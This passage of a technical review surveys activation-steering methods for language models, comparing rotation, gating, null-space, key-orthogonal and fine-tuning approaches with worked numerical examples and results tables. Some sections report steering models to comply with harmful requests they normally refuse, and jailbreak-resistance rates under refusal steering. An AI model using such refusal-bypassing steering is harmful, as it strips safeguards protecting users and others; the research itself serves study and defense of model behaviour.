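| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 96.5% | 96.4% | 1,530 | 830 |

A prompt that asked for drafts of at most five words per step also shortened the reasoning in all six cases, but by less. The 50 questions came from the same collections as the tests, which could have made the method look better than it is. However, on MATH500, a vector from GSM8K reached 88.8 per cent accuracy with 1,631 tokens, nearly as good as the vector from MATH500 itself.

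Azizi's team also tried a range of strengths on the Qwen model. Accuracy began to fall near 0.275, the strength their formula gave. This is encouraging, but the formula depends on ε, which they were free to set. Quadrupling ε would roughly double the strength.

### Restoring the length, rotating and capping

Limits on the hidden state can be applied without estimating the output, and they add almost no computation. For example, a hidden state with just two numbers, (3, 4), has a length of 5. If the steering vector points along the first number, the second represents everything unrelated to the steering.

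| Change | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Add 5 along the steering vector | (8, 4) | 8.9 |
| Add 5, then restore the original length | (4.5, 2.2) | 5 |
| Rotate until the first number is 4 | (4, 3) | 5 |
| Add 5, then cap the first number at 4 | (4, 4) | 5.7 |

Restoring the length multiplies the whole hidden state by 5/8.9, which shrinks the unrelated part from 4 to 2.2. Rotation also shrinks the unrelated part, because at a fixed length one number can grow only if the other shrinks. Capping, also known as clamping, doesn't change the unrelated part but lets the length change. A cap used without any addition would leave (3, 4) unchanged, since its first number is already below the cap of 4.

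Keeping a hidden state's length fixed also doesn't guarantee a small change. Reversing the direction of a hidden state of length 5 moves it a distance of 10 without changing its length. None of these rules limits the KL divergence, which depends on how the later layers process the new state.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a rotation doesn't have to shrink all of them. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the hidden state within a plane that contains the steering direction and one other direction. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4, 12), which has length 13. Steering by adding 5 to the first number and then restoring the length gives about (6.9, 3.5, 10.4), which shrinks both unrelated numbers. Rotating within the plane of the first two numbers can give about (4.5, 2.2, 12), which leaves the third unchanged. This rotation can never raise the first number above 5, because the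 part of the hidden state in that plane, (3, 4), has length 5.

### Testing angle and length separately

The argument for keeping a hidden state's length fixed is that its direction carries its meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this by training simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the hidden states of seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Rescaling every hidden state to the same length hardly affected the classifiers' accuracy, while classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. This was true even of Gemma-2-9B, in which the length at the end of the prompt typically varied by about 53 per cent, compared with 6 to 9 per cent in the other six models.

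They then steered each model at a layer three quarters of the way up. Two of the methods turned every hidden state to the same chosen angle with the steering vector. One kept the length fixed, and the other added as much of the vector as it needed and left the extra length in place. Aparin and Gaintseva also tried multiplying the fixed length by a number between 0.9 and 1.2. For a hidden state of length 10 that starts at right angles to the vector, with a target cosine of 0.7, the results would be:

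| Method | Part along the vector | Everything else | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, keep the length | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotate, then multiply the length by 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Add the vector | 9.8 | 10 | 14 |

All three states point in the same direction, so any difference in the output comes from their lengths. With weak steering, rotation and addition gave similar results. With strong steering, rotation caused much higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than addition did, and usually lower MMLU accuracy. At a cosine of 0.7, multiplying the length by 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the target behaviours varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. That multiplier gave the lowest perplexity in every run at that angle, but it was also the largest tested, so the best value could be higher.

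Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered hidden state of fixed length has too little room left for other information. Another possible reason is that a longer state dilutes poor outputs from the attention and feed-forward layers. These layers usually rescale the hidden state before they use it, so its length doesn't affect what they compute from it. But they add their outputs to the unscaled state, so the same output changes a longer state proportionally less. This could help if the outputs are poor because the state's direction is unusual.

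With an ordinary steering vector at a fixed strength, restoring hidden states to their original length made little difference. Rotating every hidden state through the same angle also preserved length but was much worse at high strengths. The harm therefore depended on how steering was spread across tokens as well as on length.

In a further test, they kept the hidden state's length and its angle to the steering vector constant and turned the rest of it in other directions. Perplexity rose in almost every case, most sharply along directions in which hidden states normally vary a lot. Two hidden states can therefore have the same length and the same component along the steering vector but lead to text of very different quality.

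### Rotating at selected layers

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) rotate hidden states within a plane, but only at selected layers. They compute the average hidden state for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, and select the layers where the two averages fall on opposite sides of zero along the steering direction. These are mostly middle and late layers. In early layers the two sets overlap, so rotating there would disturb the model with little benefit.

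Researchers tested Selective Steering on eight models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, steering them to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. They tried angles around the full circle in 10-degree steps and treated a perplexity above 2 as a sign of collapse. Perplexity never exceeded 2 with Selective Steering, but it often did with the two versions of Angular Steering, especially on small models. Because repetitive text can have low perplexity, the researchers also counted repeated four-token sequences. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of repeated sequences was 82 per cent with standard Angular Steering and 2 per cent with Selective Steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was slightly higher with Selective Steering than with either version of Angular Steering.

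They then gave each model 100 school mathematics problems, using the angle at which each method had most affected the target behaviour:

| Model | Original | Angular Steering | Adaptive Angular Steering | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43% | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 64% | 88% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88% | 0% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 0% | 8% | 69% |

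The adaptive version rotates only hidden states with a positive component along the steering direction, which here points from the average hidden state for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. With 100 problems, gaps of a few points could be chance, but the collapses are too large for that. Selective Steering avoided them without weakening the steering. On Qwen2.5-3B, it produced the target behaviour in 85 per cent of cases, against 51 and 70 per cent for the older versions.

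The older formula preserves the hidden state's length because it replaces the part of the hidden state inside the plane with another vector of equal length. Dang and Ngo mistakenly say it doesn't, and they blame the collapses partly on this formula. They prove only that it can still change the hidden state when set to zero degrees.

The two formulas do differ in that the older one points every hidden state at the same angle within the plane, while the new one turns each state by the same amount. Suppose two tokens have coordinates (3, 4) and (4, −3) in the plane. At 90 degrees, the older formula moves both to (0, 5), which erases the difference between them. The new one gives (−4, 3) and (3, 4), which are as far apart as before. Dang and Ngo report that results became much worse when they dropped either the new formula or the choice of layers. If the new formula does help, it is more likely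 because it keeps tokens distinct than because it preserves their length.

### Steering a random subset of tokens

Another way to limit steering is to apply it less often. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steer each token with probability p, a method called Bernoulli sparse steering. Their steering vectors come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. To make each vector, they add up the ten features that best distinguish the target behaviour from neutral text.

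They set the strength once, with steering at every token, and then lowered p. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept over 95 per cent of the reduction in toxicity, but emotional tone needed more frequent steering. On Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two tasks was wider:

| p | Reduction in toxicity score | Rise in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
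| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering half the tokens weakened the effect on toxicity only slightly, because that effect levels off early as p rises. For fear, steering half the tokens produced less than half the effect seen at p = 0.9. In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition rose with p, so steering fewer tokens made the text more fluent.

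Weaker steering at every token would also make the text more fluent, and may be the better choice. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, so steering half the tokens at full strength causes about twice as much total divergence as steering all of them at half strength. Random steering can still be better if the target behaviour needs only occasional strong steering. The tests at a fixed strength don't show which approach is better, because they don't compare the two at an equal effect on behaviour. Eshraghi and colleagues also found that the best strength tended to rise as p fell, which cancels some of the benefit of steering fewer tokens.

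In all their steered runs, the program restored the hidden state's original length, clamped its component along the steering vector to between 0 and 40, and lowered the probability of tokens that had already appeared. The first two safeguards can conflict. In the two-number example, restoring the length gives (4.5, 2.2), and capping the first number at 4 then gives (4, 2.2). This result is shorter than the original and has lost much of the original's unrelated part.

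On a subset of the Gemma toxicity prompts, turning on all three safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two-thirds. Eshraghi's team switched the safeguards on and off together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. The penalty on repeated tokens acts directly on the output and could account for much of the fall in repetition. The team used the same steering vector with and without the safeguards but compared only perplexity and repetition, so the safeguards may also have made the reduction in toxicity smaller.

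## How can steering leave unrelated inputs and computations alone?

Skipping tokens at random is as likely to skip a token that needs steering as one that doesn't. A more selective method uses a detector to steer only where the unwanted behaviour appears. Another shapes the steering vector so that it has little effect on the inputs or computations worth protecting.

### Steering on one side of a boundary

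In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) get a detector and a steering direction from the same classifier. They gave Llama-3.3-70B fifty scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. The system prompt told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. They averaged the hidden states over each answer and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a flat boundary, to separate honest from dishonest answers. The steering direction v is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary.

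During generation, the program computes each token's position along this direction, ρ = h · v, and compares it with the position of the boundary, m. If ρ is at least m, the hidden state stays as it is. Otherwise the program applies one of two rules:

target rule: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

mirror rule: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

Here s is a fixed position among the honest hidden states, and α is the steering strength. With α = 1, the mirror rule reflects the hidden state across the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0, honest answers average 2 and dishonest ones average −2. Uniform steering with α = 1 then adds 4, the gap between the averages, to every token.

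| Token's original position | Uniform steering | Target rule, s = 2 | Mirror rule, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.1 | 3.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both rules leave the token at 1 alone. The target rule moves the token at −0.1 all the way to the honest average, while the mirror rule barely moves it.

A judge model rated Llama's honesty at about 23 out of 100 under a system prompt with instructions to deflect, and at about 93 under the truthful prompt. Uniform steering and both rules raised the lower rating to between 62 and 77.

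The methods differed more on ordinary tasks. AlpacaEval compares answers to general instructions, and a steered model that writes as well as the original should win half of the comparisons. With honesty steering, Llama won about 42 per cent under the mirror rule but only about 9 per cent under the target rule or uniform steering. The target rule did badly because Llama's hidden states for neutral text lay near or below the honesty boundary, so it kept moving them to s. The mirror rule changed such tokens only slightly, even at the strength chosen for the test, α = 4. At that strength it moves a token by eight times its distance from the boundary, so it would still greatly change a neutral token far on the wrong side.

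The target rule preserved these abilities when the aim was compassion, and when the aim was honesty on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B. In conversations of five or ten turns, Llama repeated itself least under the mirror rule and most under uniform steering. On MASK, a separate test of whether models lie, the target rule raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent, while the gentler mirror rule raised it to only 75.5.

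### A separate strength for every token and layer

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the boundary with a gate g, a number between 0 and 1. At each layer, the program computes

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

h′ = (1 − g)h + g · T(h)

T(h) is the hidden state after any existing steering method has changed it, and a classifier supplies w and b. If the method adds αv, the second line becomes h + gαv. With α = 4, a token with a classifier score of 2 has a gate of 0.88 and receives a strength of about 3.5, while a token with a score of −2 has a gate of 0.12 and receives about 0.5. Every token receives some steering, but those that look unproblematic receive little.

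The researchers built the gates for toxicity using 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. They averaged the hidden states over each sentence, because the individual words weren't labelled for toxicity, and trained one classifier per layer on the averages. They used another 32 non-toxic sentences to compute the steering itself. The gate takes about two arithmetic operations for each number in the hidden state, far less computation than a transformer layer.

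To compare methods under the same limits on side effects, they used each at the strength that lowered toxicity most without raising perplexity on Wikipedia by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 per cent. The comparison included CAST, an earlier method that switches steering fully on or off depending on how closely a hidden state matches a reference direction.

| Toxicity score, % | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
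|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition with gates | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention with gates | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The gates lowered toxicity in every pairing because they allowed stronger steering within the same budget. Contrastive Activation Addition with gates also beat CAST on all three models, but Inference-Time Intervention with gates did so only on Gemma.

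In one example, gates kept steering from disrupting an unrelated story. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With Contrastive Activation Addition, the model went on to write about creating an instance of a "User" class, as if it were discussing computer code. With gates, and at twice the strength, it wrote that the old man had many children and loved them very much.

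How selective a gate is depends on how well its classifier separates the two groups. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, the gate stays near 0.5 for every token, so it adds a steering vector at about half strength everywhere.

### The cost of a wrong detection

When a detector misses a case, the model behaves as if unsteered. A false detection causes all of steering's side effects on a harmless input. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of error when CAST is used to make models refuse malicious requests.

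On harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B with CAST gave a proper answer 90.0 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the original model's 92.4 per cent. But it scored zero on two sets of mathematics problems because the detector classified them as malicious. The original model scored 45 and 81 per cent on these sets. The same thing happened on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so good results on one kind of harmless input were weak evidence of good results on another. CAST also missed attacks. Qwen2.5-7B resisted one well-known jailbreak prompt 25 per cent of the time, both with and without CAST.

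In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) measured how often two detectors fired. One was a simple classifier on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-chat, and the other was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model.

| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Adversarial test prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on hidden states | 20% | 67% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 70% |

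About 30 per cent of the adversarial prompts went unflagged, but not all of these were mistakes, because some of the prompts were not clearly harmful. False alarms matter more when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the simple classifier would flag about 200 harmless requests and have roughly a two-in-three chance of flagging the harmful one. Llama Guard 2 would avoid most of these false alarms, but it roughly doubled the memory needed. In Stickland and colleagues' tests, steering only the flagged prompts made the model slightly less resistant to attacks and much better at ordinary conversation than steering every prompt did.

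### Null spaces

AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng's team propose, works without a threshold. It adds λΔh to the hidden state, where Δ is a matrix and λ is the steering strength. The team choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones. Since r is the same for every malicious prompt, their solution simplifies to

h′ = h + λ(w · h)r

The vector w determines how much of r the program adds. To leave benign prompts unaffected, w must be orthogonal to their hidden states, so its dot product with each is zero. The set of all vectors with this property is called the null space of the benign hidden states.

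Suppose the benign hidden states are (1, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The vector w = (0, 0, 1) is orthogonal to both, so the program adds nothing to them. A malicious prompt with the hidden state h = (2, 1, 1) gives w · h = 1 and receives the full refusal vector. If its hidden state were (2, 1, 0), the dot product would be zero and the prompt would not be steered. No other choice of w would help, because (2, 1, 0) is a linear combination of the two benign states, so any vector orthogonal to both is also orthogonal to it.

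(It is the dot product that protects the benign states. Simply adding an orthogonal vector to a hidden state still changes it.)

With many real prompts, benign hidden states vary at least a little in every direction, which leaves no exact null space. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the directions in which benign states have the least weight as if they had none. They then fit w to the malicious examples using only those directions. The protection is approximate, but it held up well on four tests of ordinary ability, including the mathematics problems that CAST had failed:

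| Measure | Steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks resisted, % | None | 48 | 21 | 25 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| | AlphaSteer | 92 | 97 | 98 |
| Average ability score, % | None | 67.1 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| | Refusal vector on every prompt | 29.1 | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| | AlphaSteer | 67.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer was weakest against requests written in cipher. Llama resisted 63 per cent of these with AlphaSteer, but all of them when the refusal vector was added to every prompt, so the vector was effective and AlphaSteer was not adding enough of it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that AlphaSteer left more toxic text than gated Contrastive Activation Addition on all three models they tested.

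### How query steering scatters attention

Null spaces protect particular inputs from steering. Luo and colleagues steer the model on every input but try to protect one computation, its attention to the important parts of a text.

They steer queries. Adding λr to a query changes the score of each earlier token j by λ(r · k_j)/√d. Since softmax ignores shared shifts, only the change in the gap between two tokens, a and b, matters:

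λ r · (k_a − k_b) / √d

An attention head usually concentrates on a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 accounted for 80 per cent of a head's attention. The paper calls these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Suppose that two focus tokens each get 40 per cent of the attention and twenty tail tokens get 1 per cent each. If steering raises the tail's scores by 1 relative to the focus tokens, the tail's total share grows from 20 to 40 per cent. Each tail token still gets only about 2 per cent, but together they dilute what the head reads from the two focus tokens.

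Luo's team observed this shift in Llama-3.1-8B. They applied a power-seeking vector at a strength of 4 and checked every head at every generated token. In 31 per cent of cases, at least a tenth of the head's total attention moved from focus tokens to the tail.

Steering can make a model wrongly claim that a problem lacks necessary information. One school mathematics problem states that a pizza delivery costs $15 and asks for the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that it could not solve the problem because the cost of the pizza was missing. At a steering strength of 5, the model made this kind of mistake in 11 of 100 such problems, while the original model never did.

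### Removing part of the shift

Making r orthogonal to all differences between keys would stop steering from moving any attention, but it would also remove the steering, because a change to a query affects a head's output only by moving attention. Even removing only the directions that accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness. As in the null-space example, the useful directions lie among the protected ones.

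Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), removes only the part of r that moves attention between focus tokens and the tail. Attention can still move from one focus token to another, or within the tail. The researchers build it as follows:

1. They run the unsteered model on 4,000 examples of mathematics, instructions, everyday physics and reading comprehension, and record each head's keys and attention.
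2. For each head, they pair focus tokens with tail tokens, subtract the keys, and average the products of these differences into a matrix:

   Σ = average of (k_focus − k_tail)(k_focus − k_tail)ᵀ

The average squared change that steering makes to the gap between focus and tail scores is λ² rᵀΣr / d. To reduce this change, the method finds the few directions that account for 90 per cent of Σ and removes them from r. It ranks the heads by rᵀΣr / ‖r‖², which measures how strongly steering would move attention between focus and tail, and uses the corrected vector only in the top 20 per cent. The other heads keep the original vector.

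A head whose keys have just two numbers shows the effect. The table gives the change in each token's score, before multiplying by λ and dividing by √d:

| Token | Key | With r = (−1, 2) | With the corrected r = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus token A | (5, 1) | −3 | 2 |
| Focus token B | (5, −1) | −7 | −2 |
| Tail token C | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Tail token D | (0, −1) | −2 | −2 |

The original vector lowers the focus tokens' scores by 5 on average and leaves the tail's average unchanged. The focus and tail keys differ mainly in their first number, which accounts for 93 per cent of Σ, so SKOP removes that part of r. The corrected vector still raises A's score relative to B's, but no longer raises the tail's average score relative to the focus tokens'. Only the zero vector would leave attention entirely unchanged, because no other vector is orthogonal to both (5, 0) and (0, 2).

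### What SKOP preserved

Luo's team steered Llama-3.1-8B towards power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness. They chose the steering strength that worked best for each method and behaviour, then kept that strength for four unrelated tests covering instruction-following, science, common sense and mathematics. The comparison included SADI, an earlier method that adapts its steering to each input.

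| Method | Power-seeking, 1 to 4 | TruthfulQA | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Plain query steering | 2.55 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 2.51 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 2.49 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| CAST | 2.04 | 58.2 | 38.9 |
| SADI | 2.58 | 75.9 | 45.4 |

Luo and colleagues report that SKOP's loss of ability is 5 to 7 times smaller than that of plain query steering, while over 95 per cent of the steering effect is kept. On these Llama averages, the loss was 4.1 points instead of 32.9, a factor of eight. SADI steered more strongly than SKOP on truthfulness but lost 14 points of ability. Each method ran at the strength that maximised its steering, so the other methods would lose less ability at a more cautious setting than the table shows. However, SKOP's advantage over plain query steering held across the whole range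 of strengths tested.

Two further experiments support the explanation based on attention. The first shrank the original vectors to the length of the corrected ones. Truthfulness was about the same (64.5 against 64.1 for SKOP), but the average on common sense and mathematics was 36.4, against 62.6 for SKOP, so the corrected vectors' shorter length does not fully explain their advantage. The second experiment steered the top 20 per cent of heads with each part of the vector separately. The part that SKOP keeps produced 88 per cent of the full vector's gain in truthfulness and 21 per cent of its loss of ability.

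SKOP preserves how the model processes a prompt, but it does not keep the steered behaviour out of unrelated answers. In a mathematics problem about pizza, the model steered with SKOP gave the correct total, then added that precise payments and calculated generosity help to build influence. Over 100 problems, accuracy was 75 per cent without steering, 53 per cent with plain query steering and 70 per cent with SKOP. The average power-seeking score of the answers was 1.15 without steering, 2.50 with plain query steering and 2.43 with SKOP. Keeping such remarks out of mathematics answers would require a detector.

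Luo's team also steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched texts of up to 16,000 tokens for an inserted fact. They chose this task because it depends heavily on focused attention.

| Measure | Method | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact found, % | Original model | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| | Plain query steering | 99.5 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
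| | SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 88.2 |
| Quotation marks used, % | Plain query steering | 88.5 | 65.5 | 36.4 |
| | SKOP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 71.6 |

With plain query steering, the model increasingly failed to find the fact and keep the formatting as the text grew. With SKOP, it declined less on both, although at 16,000 tokens it still found the fact almost 10 percentage points less often than the original model. These results cover one model and one formatting instruction. SKOP also applies only to query steering, and protecting attention in the same way would be harder for vectors added to the residual stream.

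### Changing a hundred numbers instead of thousands

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, select individual numbers within the outputs of attention heads or feed-forward layers. The next weight matrix W multiplies each number x_i by its own column:

Wx = Σ x_i · (column i of W)

Changing one number strengthens or weakens one column, and different columns favour different output tokens. Llama-2-7B-chat answered 70.5 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. Steering all 128 numbers in one attention head with SADI raised this to 73.7 per cent, while steering only one of them raised it to 74.5 per cent. Changing some of the other numbers made the model worse.

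Their method, AUSteer, uses pairs of good and bad answers to find the useful numbers. For each number, it counts how often the value is higher for the good answer. A number that is higher in 90 of 100 pairs scores 0.9, and so does one that is lower in 90. Counting avoids favouring later layers, where values tend to be larger. The program takes at most 100 of the highest-scoring numbers and replaces each with

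x′ = x(1 + γ)

where γ is the steering strength times the score, with a minus sign for numbers that are lower in good answers. Because the change is proportional to x, a number close to zero on a given input hardly moves.

Across five reasoning and mathematics tasks, the better of AUSteer's two versions averaged 61.3 per cent on Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 59.5 for SADI and 56.0 for the original model. On Gemma-2-9B the figures were 84.0, 82.1 and 78.2. Choosing the numbers at random gave 79.1 on Gemma, so most of the gain came from how AUSteer selects them.

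The scores come from tasks that the steering was meant to improve, so they don't show whether the steering preserved unrelated abilities. Changing fewer numbers doesn't guarantee a smaller effect. When Feng and colleagues multiplied a single number by ever larger factors, the model's output converged on the tokens favoured by that number's column.

### Training the model to tolerate steering

In 2024, Stickland and colleagues took the opposite approach and adapted the model to the vector. Their method, KL-then-steer, first fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions while adding randomly chosen steering vectors of random strength. Training lowers

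KL(fine-tuned model with steering ‖ original model without steering)

The fine-tuned model learns to answer ordinary questions as the original would, even with a steering vector added. Some training batches omit the vector so that the model also stays close to the original without steering.

This training could cancel the effect of steering on every prompt, including the malicious ones, but it mostly didn't. The researchers think this is because the training questions were unlike jailbreak prompts. If so, the method's selectivity depends on what the training data leaves out, much as a detector's selectivity depends on its examples.

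The experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat with a vector for harmlessness. MT-Bench measures conversation quality, and the attacks come from the researchers' own set of jailbreak prompts.

| Steering strength | MT-Bench, original weights | MT-Bench, fine-tuned weights | Attacks that succeeded, original weights | Attacks that succeeded, fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.53 | 6.63 | 20.3% | 20.4% |
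| 0.5 | 6.05 | 6.43 | 19.3% | 17.7% |
| 0.75 | 4.67 | 5.17 | 17.6% | 17.6% |

The fine-tuning recovered most of the lost quality at a strength of 0.5 but only about a quarter of it at 0.75. Steering itself stopped few attacks. The paper reports a 44 per cent reduction in successful attacks for its best method, which also merges in weights from separate fine-tuning for harmlessness, but its main results table shows a reduction of about a third, from 20.3 to 13.5 per cent. The harmlessness fine-tuning alone reached 14.3 per cent.

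One round of training can prepare a model for steering with more than one vector. When steered with a vector against sycophancy, the same fine-tuned model chose the user's suggested answer less often and the correct answer more often than the original model did at the same steering strength.

But with KL-then-steer, removing the vector does not restore the original model. It leaves a fine-tuned model that scores about the same as the original on these tests but may differ on any input they do not cover. Restoring the original also requires removing the fine-tuned weights, and each new version of the model needs its own training run and checks before release.

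## What carries over from one token to the next, and what would a reset remove?

Steering at one token can affect the rest of the response, even if nobody steers again. It reaches later tokens by three routes:

1. The operator adds the same vector again at the next token.
2. The layers above the steering point compute the token's keys and values from its steered hidden state. These go into the cache, where every later token can read them.
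3. Steering changes which word the program samples, and that word becomes part of the text.

A reset replaces the cached keys and values that steering altered with ones the model computes from the same text without steering. The words generated under steering remain, because they are now part of that text. Whether to add the steering vector again at the next token is a separate decision.

### Three tokens with and without a reset

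A toy model separates the three routes. Suppose that one number records how positive a token's hidden state is, and that it has three parts:

- 1 if the token is a positive word and 0 if it is neutral
- half of the number cached for the previous token
- 2 if the operator steers at this step

The model picks a positive word next whenever the number is at least 1. The prompt is neutral, so without steering the number stays at 0.

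| Steering | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step, cache kept | 2 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 |
| Every step, cache reset each time | 2 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 3.5 |
| Step 1 only, cache kept | 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Step 1 only, then a reset | 2 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 |

With steering at every step and no resets, the number at step 3 is 5. Of this, 2 comes from adding the vector again, 1.5 from the altered cache, and 1.5 from the positive words already in the text. Resetting the cache removes only the cache's 1.5. In the last row, nothing inside the model is steered after step 1, but the model keeps choosing positive words because it is continuing a positive text.

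In the toy model, whether changes in the cache build up without limit depends on how much of its predecessor's number each token takes on. Each token takes on half, so with steering at every step the number levels off at 6 if the cache is kept and at 4 if it is reset. If each token took on all of it, the number would rise by 3 at every step without limit. Real attention can reach back to any earlier token, so only measurements can show which case real models are closer to.

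### What a reset costs

The simplest way to reset is to process the whole text again at each step. For a 200-token answer to a 100-token prompt, the model would process about 40,000 tokens in total instead of 300.

It takes less computation to keep a clean cache and run each new token through the model twice. The first pass is unsteered, and its keys and values are added to the clean cache. The second pass uses the clean cache but applies the steering. The program picks the next token from the steered output, then discards the steered keys and values. The two passes are identical up to the steering layer, so only the layers above it have to run twice. With steering at layer 13 of 32, that is 19 layers, which adds about 60 per cent to the computation.

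| Option | Vector added during the answer | Steered entries in the cache | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer every token, keep the cache | At every token | Yes, more with each token | One addition per token |
| Steer every token, reset each time | At every token | No | Up to one more pass per token |
| Edit the prompt only | Never | Yes, in the prompt | A few additions before the answer |
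| Steer a few opening tokens | Only at the start | Yes, at the start | A few additions |

All four options can change the generated words, and no reset undoes that. Methods that change only the final hidden state don't need resets because they don't change the cache.

### PPLM keeps its changes

The two papers on PPLM, the gradient method, leave some doubt about whether the altered cache carries over from one token to the next. It does in the formulas of Dathathri and colleagues, but Madotto and colleagues write that the change to the cache is zero "at the beginning of the generation", which could mean the start of each reply or of each token.

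PPLM's released code never resets the cache. In Uber AI's *run pplm* (2018), a copy of the script with some later additions by a user, the change starts at zero for every token, but the program adds it to a cache that already contains all the earlier changes. At every token, the script also runs the whole text through the model without steering to get the original next-token distribution for PPLM's two restraints. That run also produces a clean cache, so a reset would have taken almost no extra computation.

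The code also settles the order of the KL divergence in PPLM's penalty, which the paper leaves open. It is KL(steered‖original).

Stopping the updates after 20 tokens made some passages less repetitive, but it doesn't restore the original model either. The script sets the step size to zero but keeps using the altered cache, so the earlier changes still affect every new token.

The PPLM paper describes a window that limits the updates to the most recent tokens, but the script's mask selects the first entries in the cache, which belong to the oldest tokens. With a window of five and three updates per token, a 100-token passage would receive about 300 updates, nearly all of them to the same five tokens. If the published experiments used this mask, PPLM steered its word-list passages mostly by changing the cached representations of their opening words.

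### Measuring the effect of the cache alone

The most direct measurement comes from *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), a method for shortening the reasoning that some models write before they answer. These models often write "Wait" and recheck their work. At paragraph breaks, VERS adds a vector that makes the model continue the solution instead.

Vitenko built the steering vector by editing descriptions of hidden states. One trained model described each hidden state in words, including what text would probably come next. Vitenko replaced predictions of doubt with predictions of an ordinary next step, and another trained model turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states. The vector is the average difference between the two resulting states over 35 places in one solution, after scaling each difference to the same length. At full strength, the vector is as long as the hidden state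 it is added to, so each change is large.

Vitenko first checked whether the effect faded or grew over long answers. Steering acted at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. Without steering, 16 per cent of the first five paragraphs opened with a sign of doubt, rising to 47 per cent of paragraphs 31 to 50. With steering, the share never exceeded 0.5 per cent at any position. A random vector of the same length left the shares close to the unsteered ones. The steered answers also became less repetitive as they went on. These results show that the method stays stable, but they can't separate the cache's effect from that of the other routes, because the program kept adding the vector.

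A further test did separate them. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers by Qwen3-1.7B (1.93 million tokens in total) through the model twice, once adding the vector at the same breaks as before and once adding nothing. The words were the same in both runs, so any difference at a token away from a steered break had to come through the cache.

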